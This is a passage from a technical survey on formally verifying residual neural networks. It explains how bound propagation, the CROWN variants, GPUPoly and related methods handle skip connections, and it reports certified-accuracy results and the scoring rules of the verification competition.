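Repeated copying makes the error worse. If x lies in [−r, r], the error is r/2, so the computed range grows by half with every copy. Starting from [−1, 1], it reaches [−1.5, 1.5] after one copy, [−2.25, 2.25] after two and about [−58, 58] after ten. Interval arithmetic avoids this growth because it subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] and returns [−1, 1] every time, but it doesn't track how the copy relates to x. A verifier that combines the two methods keeps the range at [−1, 1], while the error in the relation to x still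 grows by ½ per copy. After four copies, the relation shows only that the copy is within 2 of x, which is true of any two values in [−1, 1].

The connection to x matters when the branch cancels part of its input. Suppose a block computes y = x − ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1]. Then y is 0 when x is positive and equals x when x is negative, so its true range is [−1, 0].

| Treatment of the skip connection | Computed range of y |
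|---|---|
| Exact | [−1, 0] |
| Linear bounds, with x kept as it is | [−1, 0.5] |
| Linear bounds, with x copied by two ReLUs | [−1.5, 1] |
| Interval arithmetic | [−2, 1] |

When the verifier keeps x as it is, the upper bound is x − x/2 = x/2, which is at most 0.5. Copying x extends the range by another 0.5 on each side, making it 2.5 times as wide as the true range.

A complete verifier can still recover the exact answer, because splitting at x = 0 makes both copying ReLUs linear, but every copied value may need its own split. The worked example in *Reluplex* uses almost the same pair of neurons, with x entering one ReLU and −x the other. Katz and colleagues describe the output as identical to the input. Their equations add the two ReLUs instead of subtracting them, which gives |x|, but the example only concerns inputs from 0 to 1, where |x| = x. Reluplex checked whether the output could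 lie between 0.5 and 1 and found a satisfying input, 0.5, without any split.

A constant shift removes the error altogether. If x is never below −1, then x + 1 is never negative, and

ReLU(x + 1) − 1 = x

This ReLU is always on, so its linear bounds are exact, and the copy needs one neuron instead of two. The user has to know a lower limit on x, but it can be loose, because ReLU(x + 1000) − 1000 is just as exact, apart from rounding. The rewritten network matches the original only on inputs where the limit holds. Since pixel brightness has a fixed range, one constant for each neuron can cover every possible image.

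The original ResNet block of 2015 does not need the shift, because the values passed from block to block are never negative. However, the verifier's lower limits must reflect this. If the verifier bounds the earlier ReLU from below by x/2 on [−1, 1], it gets a lower limit of −½ for a value that cannot be negative, and then treats the copying neuron as unstable. Using the tighter interval limit of 0 solves the problem. Neither method always gives the tighter limit, so Chen Liu and colleagues compute both at every layer and keep the tighter one.

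Pre-activation blocks made 1,001-layer networks much more accurate, but they also make a network more awkward to rewrite as a chain, because a user has to use the shift or the pair of ReLUs. The rewritten network is large even with the best choice of copies. Each basic block in the first stage of the 20-layer CIFAR-10 network needs 16,384 copying neurons, as many as there are ReLUs inside its branch.

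### Worst-case difficulty with and without skip connections

The rewriting also shows that residual networks are not fundamentally harder to verify than plain ones in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, by translating a logic problem called 3-SAT into a verification query. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause.

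With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

For each clause, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Where the clause asks for a variable to be false, the network uses 1 − x instead of x. The values for n clauses add up to n exactly when every clause is satisfied, so a method that can decide whether the network's output can reach n can also solve 3-SAT.

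A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, however, and setting them all to ½ satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues therefore add neurons that compute

max(0, c − x) + max(0, x − 1 + c)

for each input x and a small constant c. They require the result to lie between 0 and c, which they say forces x to be close to 0 or 1. As printed, this condition has no effect, because every x from 0 to 1 meets it. The proof is easy to repair by requiring the result to equal c, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.

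*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) avoids the additional condition by using a different network, with four ReLUs per clause. Rounding its inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so fractional inputs give no advantage. The paper also proves that verification stays hard after small random changes to every weight, under the standard assumption that randomized algorithms cannot solve all NP problems efficiently. Hard cases therefore do not depend on finely tuned weights, but they still start from networks designed to be hard, and the theorem does not cover typical trained ones.

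Two translations show that plain and residual ReLU networks share this worst case. The copying neurons turn any residual network into a plain one, adding at most two neurons for each value at each layer the shortcut skips. The plain network is therefore larger, but not exponentially larger.

For the opposite direction, take a plain network with input x and two hidden layers, z₁ and z₂. Build a residual network whose main path is wide enough to hold all three, and start with zeros in the places reserved for z₁ and z₂. The first block's branch reads x, computes z₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and adds it to the first group of zeros. The next block reads z₁ and adds z₂ to the remaining group:

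(x, 0, 0) → (x, z₁, 0) → (x, z₁, z₂)

A final linear layer takes z₂ as input. Every shortcut is an identity shortcut, and the number of ReLUs has not changed. If the inputs are non-negative, as pixel values are, the construction also works with the 2015 blocks, because the ReLU after each addition changes nothing. The same procedure works for any number of layers. A fast method for verifying every residual network would therefore also verify every plain one, and vice versa.

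Some architectures do make verification easier. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, study two-level lattice networks, which compute the maximum of several minimums of linear functions. An example with one input is

max(min(x, 2 − x), min(x − 3, 5 − x))

whose graph has one peak at x = 1 and another at x = 4. The choice of which linear function determines the output can change only where two of the functions are equal. With several inputs, these places are flat surfaces that cut the input space into regions. Inside each region the network is a single linear function, and linear programming can settle the query there.

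For a fixed number of inputs, the number of regions grows polynomially with the size of the network, but it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, ten linear functions form 45 pairs, and the surfaces where the functions in a pair are equal divide the input space into at most 1,036 regions with two inputs but up to 4.3 billion with ten. The method therefore suits small controllers rather than image classifiers. Converting a deep network to lattice form may also require exponentially more neurons. Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer.

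The lattice form helps with verification because its weights list every linear function the network can compute, whereas a skip connection provides no such list. Even with a constant number of inputs, verifying deep networks in general remains NP-hard, as *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows.

The same work proved that checking the linear regions one by one is essentially the best possible method if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The hypothesis that 3-SAT requires exponential time was a standard assumption when the paper appeared in 2025. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The lower bound has therefore lost its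 support, although this does not by itself show that a faster method exists. The NP-completeness results still stand because they do not depend on the hypothesis.

### Running a residual network backwards

Wong and colleagues removed the chain from the definition of a network. In their formulation, layer i may read every earlier layer:

z_i = f_{i1}(z_1) + f_{i2}(z_2) + … + f_{i,i−1}(z_{i−1})

A plain network uses only the last term. A residual block also uses an earlier one, whose function is the identity.

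To prove robustness, their method computes a lower bound on the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival. It runs a second network, called the dual network, from the output back to the input. The dual network passes along coefficients that describe how strongly the score difference depends on each value in the original network. A linear layer multiplies the coefficients by its transposed weight matrix. A ReLU multiplies them by 0 if it is always off, by 1 if it is always on, and by u/(u − l) if it is unstable.

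Skip connections remain in the dual network but run in the opposite direction. The coefficient of a block's input is the sum of the coefficients that return through the branch and the shortcut, just as gradients add up in backpropagation. For the block y = x − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], a coefficient of 1 at the output returns as 1 through the shortcut and −½ through the branch, for a total of ½. The method improves on interval arithmetic because it takes absolute values and multiplies by ε only at the pixels, after the two contributions have partly cancelled.

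Skip connections complicated the proof that these bounds are valid. The usual derivation handles each layer's equation separately, but with skip connections several equations can contain the same value. Wong and colleagues solved this by grouping the terms according to each layer's input instead of its output. Each operation then has its own dual rule, and a program can assemble the rules for any architecture, much as machine-learning software assembles gradients.

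Wong and colleagues mainly aimed to train networks whose robustness is easy to prove, by minimising a loss based on these bounds. Exact bounds took too much computation to use during training, because they require a separate pass for every pixel and every unstable ReLU. They therefore estimated the sums of absolute values by multiplying the terms by random numbers from a Cauchy distribution, adding them up, and taking the median size of the result over 50 repetitions. After training, one can compute the bounds exactly.

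The largest network they trained on CIFAR-10 had four residual blocks, with 16, 16, 32 and 64 channels. The table compares it with two plain convolutional networks, using accuracies converted from the error rates in the paper.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Standard, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 | Standard, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small plain | 6,244 | 47.3% | 61.1% | 20.8% | 27.8% |
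| Large plain | 62,464 | 53.4% | 68.7% | 16.6% | 19.4% |
| Residual | 107,496 | 53.9% | 68.3% | 21.8% | 28.7% |

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. It differs between the two radii because Wong and colleagues trained a separate network for each.

The previous best certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 had been 20%, so these were large gains for 2018, but the skip connections contributed little to them. The residual network's certified accuracy was only half a percentage point higher than the large plain network's, though it had 1.7 times as many neurons and took 3.6 times as long to train. At ε = 8/255, it did much better than the large plain network but only one point better than the small one. The experiment showed that the method works on residual networks, but not whether skip connections make a network easier to certify.

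All three networks lost a lot of standard accuracy. The 20-layer ResNet of 2015 reached 91.25% on the same test images with far fewer weights than the residual network in the table. Wong and colleagues explain that the robust loss penalises large weights so heavily that many of a network's kernels shrink to zero. As a partial remedy, they trained a sequence of networks, each on the examples that the earlier ones could not certify. A sequence of residual networks raised certified accuracy at 2/255 to 63.6%, but standard accuracy fell to 64.1%.

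### Adding up all the paths

Chen Liu and colleagues reached a similar formulation without a dual network. They allow a weight matrix from any layer to any later one, and replace each ReLU with a slope times its input plus a bounded error term. The effect of one layer on a later layer is the sum over all paths between them, where each path contributes the product of the weights and slopes along it.

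These are the paths that Veit and colleagues counted in trained ResNets, but a verifier does not have to list them. It has already computed the effect of layer j on each layer that feeds layer i + 1. It multiplies each of these effects by one slope and one weight matrix, then adds the results to get the total effect of j on i + 1. According to Chen Liu and colleagues, the number of matrix multiplications grows only with the square of the number of layers, as it does in a plain network.

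This method was developed to give each pixel its own perturbation radius. If a network ignores the corner of an image, the pixels there can change a lot without affecting the answer, but a single radius for all pixels doesn't allow for that. On handwritten digits, a plain network with three layers of 300 neurons, trained to resist attacks, had an average certified radius of 0.051 when all pixels shared one radius. With separate radii, the geometric mean was 0.140. All the networks in the reported experiments were plain and fully connected, so the derivation for skip connections remained untested.

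CNN-Cert, another method from this period, carried linear bounds through convolutional networks and included a rule for residual blocks.

### Training a ResNet-34 for provable robustness

The residual network that Wong and colleagues trained was much smaller than a standard ResNet. In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020) set out to train a ResNet-34. They chose it because it was the smallest network in the original ResNet paper by He and colleagues that they considered a milestone towards ImageNet, though they also trained the 18-layer network from that paper. They worked on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255.

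The DiffAI system represents each value in the network as a centre plus error terms, which range over [−1, 1] after scaling. An error term can belong to one value or be shared by several, and this mixed representation is called a hybrid zonotope. Suppose that x = e, where e is a shared term. A branch that computes −0.9x then gives −0.9e, and the sum of branch and shortcut is exactly 0.1e. If every value has only its own private error term, the terms don't cancel and the bounds are the same as in interval arithmetic.

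Shared error terms make bounds tighter but take time and memory. Mirman and colleagues therefore let the designer insert "abstract layers", which affect the calculation of bounds but leave the network's outputs unchanged. Some of these layers turn private error terms into shared ones, and others merge shared terms back into private ones to reduce computation. On a 12-layer residual network, a few well-placed abstract layers raised certified accuracy from 17.7% to 19.6%, while standard accuracy fell from 29.4% to 29.0%.

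Depth caused a separate problem because interval widths in a network such as ResNet-18 can grow exponentially from layer to layer until the numbers are too large for the computer to represent. Training then has no usable loss. Mirman and colleagues dealt with this partly by training with boxes around random points near each image, instead of a box centred on the image, and gradually enlarging them. On an 18-layer network with four skip connections, training with centred boxes produced 10.2% accuracy, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Boxes around random points gave 28.5% standard and 20.5% certified accuracy.

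The table shows the best certified result for several of their networks.

| Network | Neurons | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny, 12 layers | 312,000 | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 748,000 | 35.1% | 19.5% |
| ResNet-Large | 639,000 | 38.1% | 3.0% |
| DenseNet-100 | 967,000 | 36.4% | 21.9% |

DenseNet-100 has 99 layers and many more skip connections than a ResNet. Mirman and colleagues verified it only with interval arithmetic because of its size. A method with tighter bounds might have certified more images.

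These were the largest provably trained networks at the time, and later training methods have improved on their accuracies. Greater size did not raise certified accuracy. The 12-layer network had the highest certified accuracy in the table, and the ResNet-34 could be certified on fewer than one test image in five. The residual network of Wong and colleagues had already reached 21.8% certified accuracy at this radius with about a seventh as many neurons as the ResNet-34, although its standard accuracy was lower. Mirman and colleagues did not compare their system directly with the interval training of Gowal and colleagues, whose public code did not include residual networks.

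ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 needed no abstract layers beyond one just before the output. Mirman and colleagues suggest that skip connections made these networks easier to train. A network with short paths from input to output could first learn as if it were small, which keeps the bounds tight, and then use more of its branches where they do not loosen the bounds too much. Veit and colleagues similarly found that most of the gradient in ordinary training passes through short paths.

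The poor result for ResNet-Large is consistent with this explanation, because even its shortest path from input to output is long. But they also trained that network with a different scheme and stopped after 100 passes through the data because each pass was slow. All the networks they evaluated had skip connections, so their experiments cannot show whether a plain 34-layer network would have done worse.

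## 2020 to 2021: computing bounds on networks with branches and sums

By 2019, researchers had derived linear bounds for networks with skip connections, but most programs still supported only particular architectures. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) removed this restriction by representing the network as a computation graph, in which each node is one operation with its own rule for computing bounds.

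### Passing coefficients back through an addition

The method extends CROWN's backward substitution from chains to graphs. To find an upper limit on an output, the program attaches a coefficient to each value in the network and works back towards the input:

1. Start with a coefficient of 1 on the output and 0 everywhere else.
2. At a linear layer, multiply the coefficients by the weights, and add the effect of the biases to a running constant.
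3. At an addition, pass the coefficient unchanged to both inputs.
4. At an unstable ReLU, use the upper line if the coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative.
5. Where two paths rejoin, add their coefficients before going further back.
6. At the input, find the largest value of the resulting linear function over the allowed inputs.

For a lower limit, the program swaps the two lines in step 4 and takes the smallest value in step 6.

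Take the earlier block y = x − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], whose true range is [−1, 0] and for which interval arithmetic returns [−2, 1]. In the backward pass, the addition sends a coefficient of 1 to the shortcut and 1 to the branch. The minus sign in the branch turns its coefficient into −1, so the ReLU gets its lower line, αx, and the branch returns −α. The two paths rejoin at x with a total of 1 − α:

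y ≤ (1 − α)x

With α = 1, the upper limit is 0, which is exact, but with α = 0 it is 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. The lower limit does not depend on α because it uses the ReLU's upper line. It is the smallest value of x − (x + 1)/2, which is −1.

Where the paths rejoin, the program can get a tighter limit by adding their coefficients before it replaces the ReLU with a line. Suppose x is the output of an earlier ReLU, x = ReLU(w) with w in [−1, 1], and the branch computes −0.9x. The coefficients 1 and −0.9 add up to 0.1, and the upper line then gives the exact upper limit, 0.1. If the program replaced the ReLU separately for each path, it would use the upper line for the coefficient 1 and the lower line for −0.9. The best limit it could then reach, with α = 5/9, is 0.5, which is valid but five times the exact one.

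Xu, Shi and colleagues prevent this with a counter at each node, which records how many later operations have yet to return a coefficient. The program processes a node only when its counter reaches zero. LeCates and Wu use the same counters in a newer program, described in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026). They list them among the features that set their work apart, although the 2020 algorithm already had them. They also point out that the program must send a constant along only one of the two paths, or it would count the constant twice when the paths meet.

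Xu, Shi and colleagues prove that the result is sound on any graph without loops. Each step replaces a term with a valid bound on it, so the whole expression remains a valid bound, and at the end only the inputs have coefficients. A user who adds a new operation has to supply and check only the rule for that operation.

### Tuning the slopes

No fixed α suits every ReLU. Setting α = 1 is exact for the block above, but for a lower limit on ReLU(x) alone, α = 0 gives the correct answer, 0, and α = 1 gives −1. Sometimes the best α lies between 0 and 1. The block y = x − 2 · ReLU(x) equals −|x|, so its range on [−1, 1] is also [−1, 0]. Its total coefficient at x is 1 − 2α, so α = 0 and α = 1 both give an upper limit of 1, and only α = ½ gives the exact limit, 0.

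CROWN's fixed rule sets the slope at each neuron by comparing only u and |l|. For x − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], it gives the right slope, 1, and an upper limit of 0. If the range of x grows slightly, to [−1.1, 1], the slope switches to 0 and the upper limit jumps to 1, though the true maximum is still 0.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead chooses the slopes with gradient steps, a method now known as α-CROWN. Each rule in the backward pass is differentiable, so standard training software can compute how the final bound would change if any α changed. The program moves every α in the direction that tightens the bound, then clips each α to between 0 and 1. Every value in that range gives a sound bound, so the user can stop the search at any time.

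The best slope for a ReLU depends on the quantity being bounded, so one ReLU can need several slopes. LeCates and Wu keep separate slopes for lower and upper bounds, and for each layer where a backward pass starts.

### Why intermediate layers take most of the time

The lines around an unstable ReLU depend on the limits l and u of its input, so the program must compute these limits for every ReLU before the final pass. It gets tight limits by treating the neurons of each hidden layer as outputs and running a backward pass from them too.

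These extra passes are far larger than the final one. For a classifier with ten classes, the final pass has nine rows of coefficients, one for each rival score. A pass from one first-stage layer of the 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 has 16,384 rows. At four bytes each, the coefficients that link this layer to another of the same size take up about 1.1 GB if stored in full. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, put the total at about n² · N³ operations for n layers of up to N neurons. Each step back multiplies two N × N matrices, which takes about N³ operations by the standard method, and later layers need more steps to reach the input. The work therefore grows fourfold when the depth doubles and eightfold when the width doubles.

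This computation helps later in the network, because tighter limits leave fewer ReLUs unstable and shrink the triangles of the rest. α-CROWN uses this effect by tuning the slopes in all the passes together. For fixed limits l and u, a linear programming solver gives the best bound that the triangles allow. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that α-CROWN could give tighter bounds than such a solver, because tuning the slopes also improves the limits, which the solver keeps fixed. This result is consistent with the barrier that Salman and colleagues measured in 2019, because they had used linear programming to compute the intermediate limits as well as the final bounds.

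Tuning for the final bound can also loosen an intermediate bound. LeCates and Wu therefore save the tightest bounds found so far and use only those.

An alternative that takes less computation is to compute the intermediate bounds by interval arithmetic and use a backward pass only for the final bounds. This works best on networks trained with interval bounds.

### auto_LiRPA: bounds for any graph

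Xu, Shi and colleagues released their program as auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that automatically derives the bounds for networks written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework. They used it to train three image networks with skip connections: a DenseNet, a WideResNet (a residual network with more channels per layer) and a ResNeXt (whose residual branches are split into parallel groups).

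For training, Xu, Shi and colleagues combined interval limits with one backward pass, which takes little computation, and they also made that pass smaller. Earlier programs bounded the correct class's lead over each other class, which takes one row of coefficients per class, and then computed the loss from those bounds. They instead added the loss to the graph and bounded it directly, so the pass needs only one row. With 1,000 classes, this makes the pass about 1,000 times smaller.

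The WideResNet needed 19 seconds and 7.2 GB of memory for one pass through CIFAR-10 in ordinary training, and 75 seconds and 22 GB with the bounds. Without the single-row method, the WideResNet ran out of memory on four graphics processors. The ResNeXt fit in memory without the method, but needed 133 seconds and 44 GB, compared with 56 seconds and 19 GB with it.

The table gives the certified accuracy of the trained networks, converted from error rates. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.

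| Network | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 33.4% | 12.7% |
| DenseNet | 32.4% | 14.6% |
| WideResNet | 32.2% | 15.9% |
| ResNeXt | 31.8% | 13.1% |

On CIFAR-10, these figures are well above the 23.2% that Mirman and colleagues reached with a residual network at the same radius. The gain did not come from skip connections, since the plain network did best. On Tiny ImageNet the WideResNet did best, but the four networks differ in many ways besides their skip connections. Training with interval arithmetic alone lowered the CIFAR-10 results by two to three percentage points for all four networks, so the linear bounds in the last pass helped slightly but consistently.

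The same library computed bounds for a transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences, where the allowed change was replacing words with synonyms. After ordinary training, the transformer classified 82.0% of the test sentences correctly. With one word replaced, interval arithmetic certified only 0.6% of the sentences, while linear bounds throughout the network certified 65.0%. With up to six words replaced, linear bounds certified 38.7%. Training with bounds raised that share to about 77% and lowered standard accuracy to 78.5%. This transformer was far smaller than today's language models, but the result shows how much a proof can depend on tracking shared inputs.

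### GPUPoly: residual networks on a graphics processor

Müller and colleagues instead wrote a specialized verifier, GPUPoly, for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. It runs on a graphics processor and computes the same bounds as DeepPoly, a 2019 method equivalent to CROWN. General matrix software ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons, because most of the coefficients it stored were zero.

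GPUPoly stores only the coefficients that can differ from zero. A neuron after two 3×3 convolutions depends on a 5×5 patch of the earlier grid, which is 400 of the grid's 16,384 values if there are 16 channels. In a residual block, GPUPoly works back through the branch and the shortcut separately. The branch produces coefficients for the whole patch, while an identity shortcut produces them for only one position, so GPUPoly has to align the two sets before adding them at the start of the block.

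GPUPoly also reduces computation by stopping early. It first computes rough bounds by interval arithmetic, then runs backward passes only for neurons whose ReLU might still be unstable. During a pass, it checks the bounds repeatedly and drops a neuron once the sign of its input is certain. This loses no precision, because a ReLU is exactly linear when the sign of its input is fixed.

GPUPoly also accounts for rounding errors, which most verifiers ignore. It stores each coefficient as a small interval and rounds the ends outwards, which doubles the memory and more than doubles the arithmetic.

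Müller and colleagues tested six residual networks on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using one processor with 16 GB of memory. The "PGD" networks were trained on attacked images, and the "DiffAI" networks were trained on bounds, using the system of Mirman and colleagues. The column for interval limits shows how many images could be verified with the combination that needs less computation.

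| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Correctly classified | Proved, interval limits | Proved, GPUPoly | Median time, GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 768 | 0 | 651 (85%) | 11.7 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 0 | 648 (79%) | 397 s |
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 371 | 203 | 244 (66%) | 4.0 ms |
| SkipNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 321 | 114 | 260 (81%) | 16.5 ms |
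| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 138 | 268 (72%) | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 126 | 229 (64%) | 34.5 ms |

Percentages are shares of the correctly classified images. The best-known figure from this work is a median time of 34.5 milliseconds for a network of nearly a million neurons. That network misclassifies almost two thirds of unaltered images, and its training left few unstable ReLUs, so most backward passes end immediately. When they do not, the time can be orders of magnitude longer. The PGD-trained ResNet18 has the same number of neurons as the DiffAI version but took over 20,000 times as long.

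The proofs for the two PGD networks, which are residual networks trained for accuracy under attack, also cover very little. A radius of 1/500 is about half of one brightness level, so no other image stored in whole levels lies within it. The proofs are still useful as a test of the bounds. With interval limits for the hidden layers, the final pass proved no images on these networks. Full backward passes, which take more computation, proved about four in five.

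### Summarizing a block

Bounds also take less computation if a backward pass can cross several layers in one step. In *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhong, Ta and colleagues (2021) divide a network into segments and summarize each one with a lower and an upper linear bound on every output in terms of the segment's inputs. Later passes use the summary instead of the layers inside, so the program can delete its stored data about those layers. In a residual network the natural segment is the residual block, because cutting a block in the middle would leave a shortcut that jumps over the cut.

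A summary saves work by fixing the choice of lines in advance, but some terms that would have cancelled no longer do. In a small example from the paper, two values inside a segment, a and b, produce the outputs p = a + b and q = a − b. A later layer needs an upper limit on p + q/2. Working layer by layer, the program first simplifies this to 1.5a + 0.5b, cancelling half of b before replacing b with a line. The summary has already replaced b with its upper line in p and its lower line in q, and two different lines cannot cancel in the same way. The summary therefore gives a final range of [1, 6] instead of [1, 5.5].

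On a large network, a DiffAI-trained ResNet-18, DeepPoly took about 41 hours for one image on an ordinary processor. Block summaries, with each backward pass limited to four steps, took 54 minutes per image on average. A second version, which expresses every summary directly in terms of the pixels, took 16 minutes and lowered peak memory on one image from 20.6 GB to 11.4 GB.

Zhong and colleagues could not measure how much precision their pixel-based summaries lost on residual networks, because DeepPoly exceeded their three-hour limit on every image. GPUPoly allows a rough comparison, since it is as precise as DeepPoly and both teams used the same radius. The summaries verified 29 of 46 correctly classified images for ResNet-18 (63%) and 22 of 39 for ResNet-34 (56%), while GPUPoly verified 72% and 64%. On SkipNet18, the summaries verified a larger share than GPUPoly, 88% against 81%, which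 can only be because the two teams used different sets of images. The other two gaps are also uncertain because the sets were so small.

GPUPoly took milliseconds on a ResNet-18 of the same size, trained the same way, so early stopping and a graphics processor saved much more time than summaries did. Zhong and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

### From bounds to complete answers

When these methods give no answer, a complete verifier can use them inside branch and bound. On each side of a split, the program sets the slope of both lines bounding the ReLU to the ReLU's exact slope, 1 or 0. The rest of the backward pass stays the same, so splitting works the same way on a residual network as on a plain one.

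Xu, Zhang and colleagues used α-CROWN to bound the cases and processed 200 to 400 of them at once on a graphics processor. On a deep convolutional network for CIFAR-10, their program took an average of 82 seconds per property and ran out of time on 1.6% of properties. BaBSR, a verifier that used linear programming with the same rule for choosing splits, took 2,855 seconds and ran out of time on 54%. Their program examined about four times as many cases as BaBSR (1,439 against 365) but spent much less time on each. Xu, Zhang and colleagues do not describe any of their three test networks as residual.

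Changing the lines is not quite enough to make the verifier complete. For example, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) is never negative on [−1, 1]. Splitting both ReLUs gives four cases, one of which has x ≤ 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0. No input satisfies both conditions, but the verifier sets the first ReLU to 0 and the second to x − 0.5, obtains y = 0.5 − x, and computes a lower bound of −0.5 at x = 1. It cannot prove this case, and no ReLUs remain to split. Xu, Zhang and colleagues prove that a verifier of this kind is incomplete unless it detects such empty cases. They use a linear programming solver to detect them, but only when bound propagation can make no further progress.

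β-CROWN, introduced in 2021, brings the conditions themselves into the backward pass. Each split adds a new variable β ≥ 0, and the program tunes these variables together with the slopes. In the empty case above, the condition x ≤ 0 means that βx is never positive, so adding it to y can only lower the result:

y ≥ 0.5 − x + βx

With β = 1, the lower limit is 0.5, so the program has proved the case without a solver. α,β-CROWN combines tuned slopes with these split variables and uses auto_LiRPA to compute its bounds.

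Cutting planes tighten the bounds without a split. A cutting plane is a linear condition on several neurons that holds for every input but rules out some combinations of values that the separate triangles allow. Rewriting a residual network as a chain uses pairs of ReLUs to copy values, and the condition ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x makes each copy exact. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, two extensions of β-CROWN, use cutting planes that they find with an integer programming solver.

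*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these stages on small changes to images, measured instead by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, α-CROWN certified 1.5% of the images, β-CROWN 36% and GCP-CROWN 41%. Splitting and cutting planes cannot make up for very loose initial bounds. On a convolutional network with 65,000 neurons, the three methods certified 2.5%, 5% and 6% of the images, although attacks suggested that up to 72.5% could be robust.

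### Bounding methods of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has extended bound propagation in several directions, and only some of it includes tests on residual networks.

LeCates and Wu tested residual networks with Luna, their C++ implementation of α-CROWN, which they wrote so that verifiers in languages other than Python could use the method. On a benchmark of residual networks for CIFAR-100, with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, Luna and auto_LiRPA produced ranges of the same average width on a graphics processor. Luna took 13 seconds per instance and auto_LiRPA took 25. On ordinary processors, with a limit of 300 seconds, Luna finished 170 of 200 instances and auto_LiRPA finished 100. Luna also produced slightly tighter ranges on two other benchmarks with residual networks, both related to control systems. The experiments measured how tight the bounds were and how quickly they were computed, but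 tighter bounds do not necessarily allow a verifier to prove more properties.

In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) encrypt the computation so that a model's owner and a data owner can verify robustness without showing each other the weights or the image. Their program supports only fully connected ReLU networks, so they did not test residual ones.

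SDP-CROWN addresses the poor results for the ℓ2 norm. The allowed images form a ball, but ordinary bound propagation encloses the possible values at each layer in a box. The corners of a box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. Chiu, Chen and colleagues derive linear bounds that only have to hold inside the ball. For −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the ball of radius 1, the box gives the lower bound −x₁/2 − x₂/2 − 1. Requiring the bound to hold only inside the ball raises the constant from −1 to −0.71.

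On the network with 65,000 neurons, this raised certified accuracy from 2.5% to 63.5%. The test networks, none of which is described as residual, were all trained in a way that kept their Lipschitz constants small. Even a crude bound, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, certified 47.5%.

The method that Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* depends much less on Lipschitz training. A linear layer turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in an axis-aligned ellipsoid that can be far larger. The new method keeps a description of the tilted shape. It also tunes the slopes of the linear bounds freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN. On a CIFAR-10 network without Lipschitz training, SDP-CROWN certified 9% of the images and β-CROWN 12.5%. The new method certified 39.5%, and 49%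 with branch and bound. Attacks showed that at most 63.5% could be certified. Again, the paper doesn't describe any of its test networks as residual.

Both ℓ2 papers define a network as a chain of layers, and adding a skip connection would again raise the problem of shared inputs. If a program bounded the two paths separately and added the radii, the resulting ball would be too large wherever the branch cancels part of its input. The backward pass could still combine the coefficients correctly, but its linear bounds would have to hold over that larger ball.

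## 2021 to 2026: residual networks in the verification competition

Researchers who publish a new verifier usually choose their own networks, images and hardware, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run many verifiers on the same problems every year since 2020. Several of its benchmarks use residual networks.

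### How the competition works

An instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with 100 test images. The time limits in a benchmark can total at most six hours. Each team chooses among cloud machines of equal cost, for example one with a 24 GB graphics processor or one with 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor.

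A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool that guesses must be right more than 15 times out of 16 to gain points. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, which means a benchmark with 18 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to supply it, and the organisers run the network on it. Nobody checks the proofs, so a false proof loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same property.

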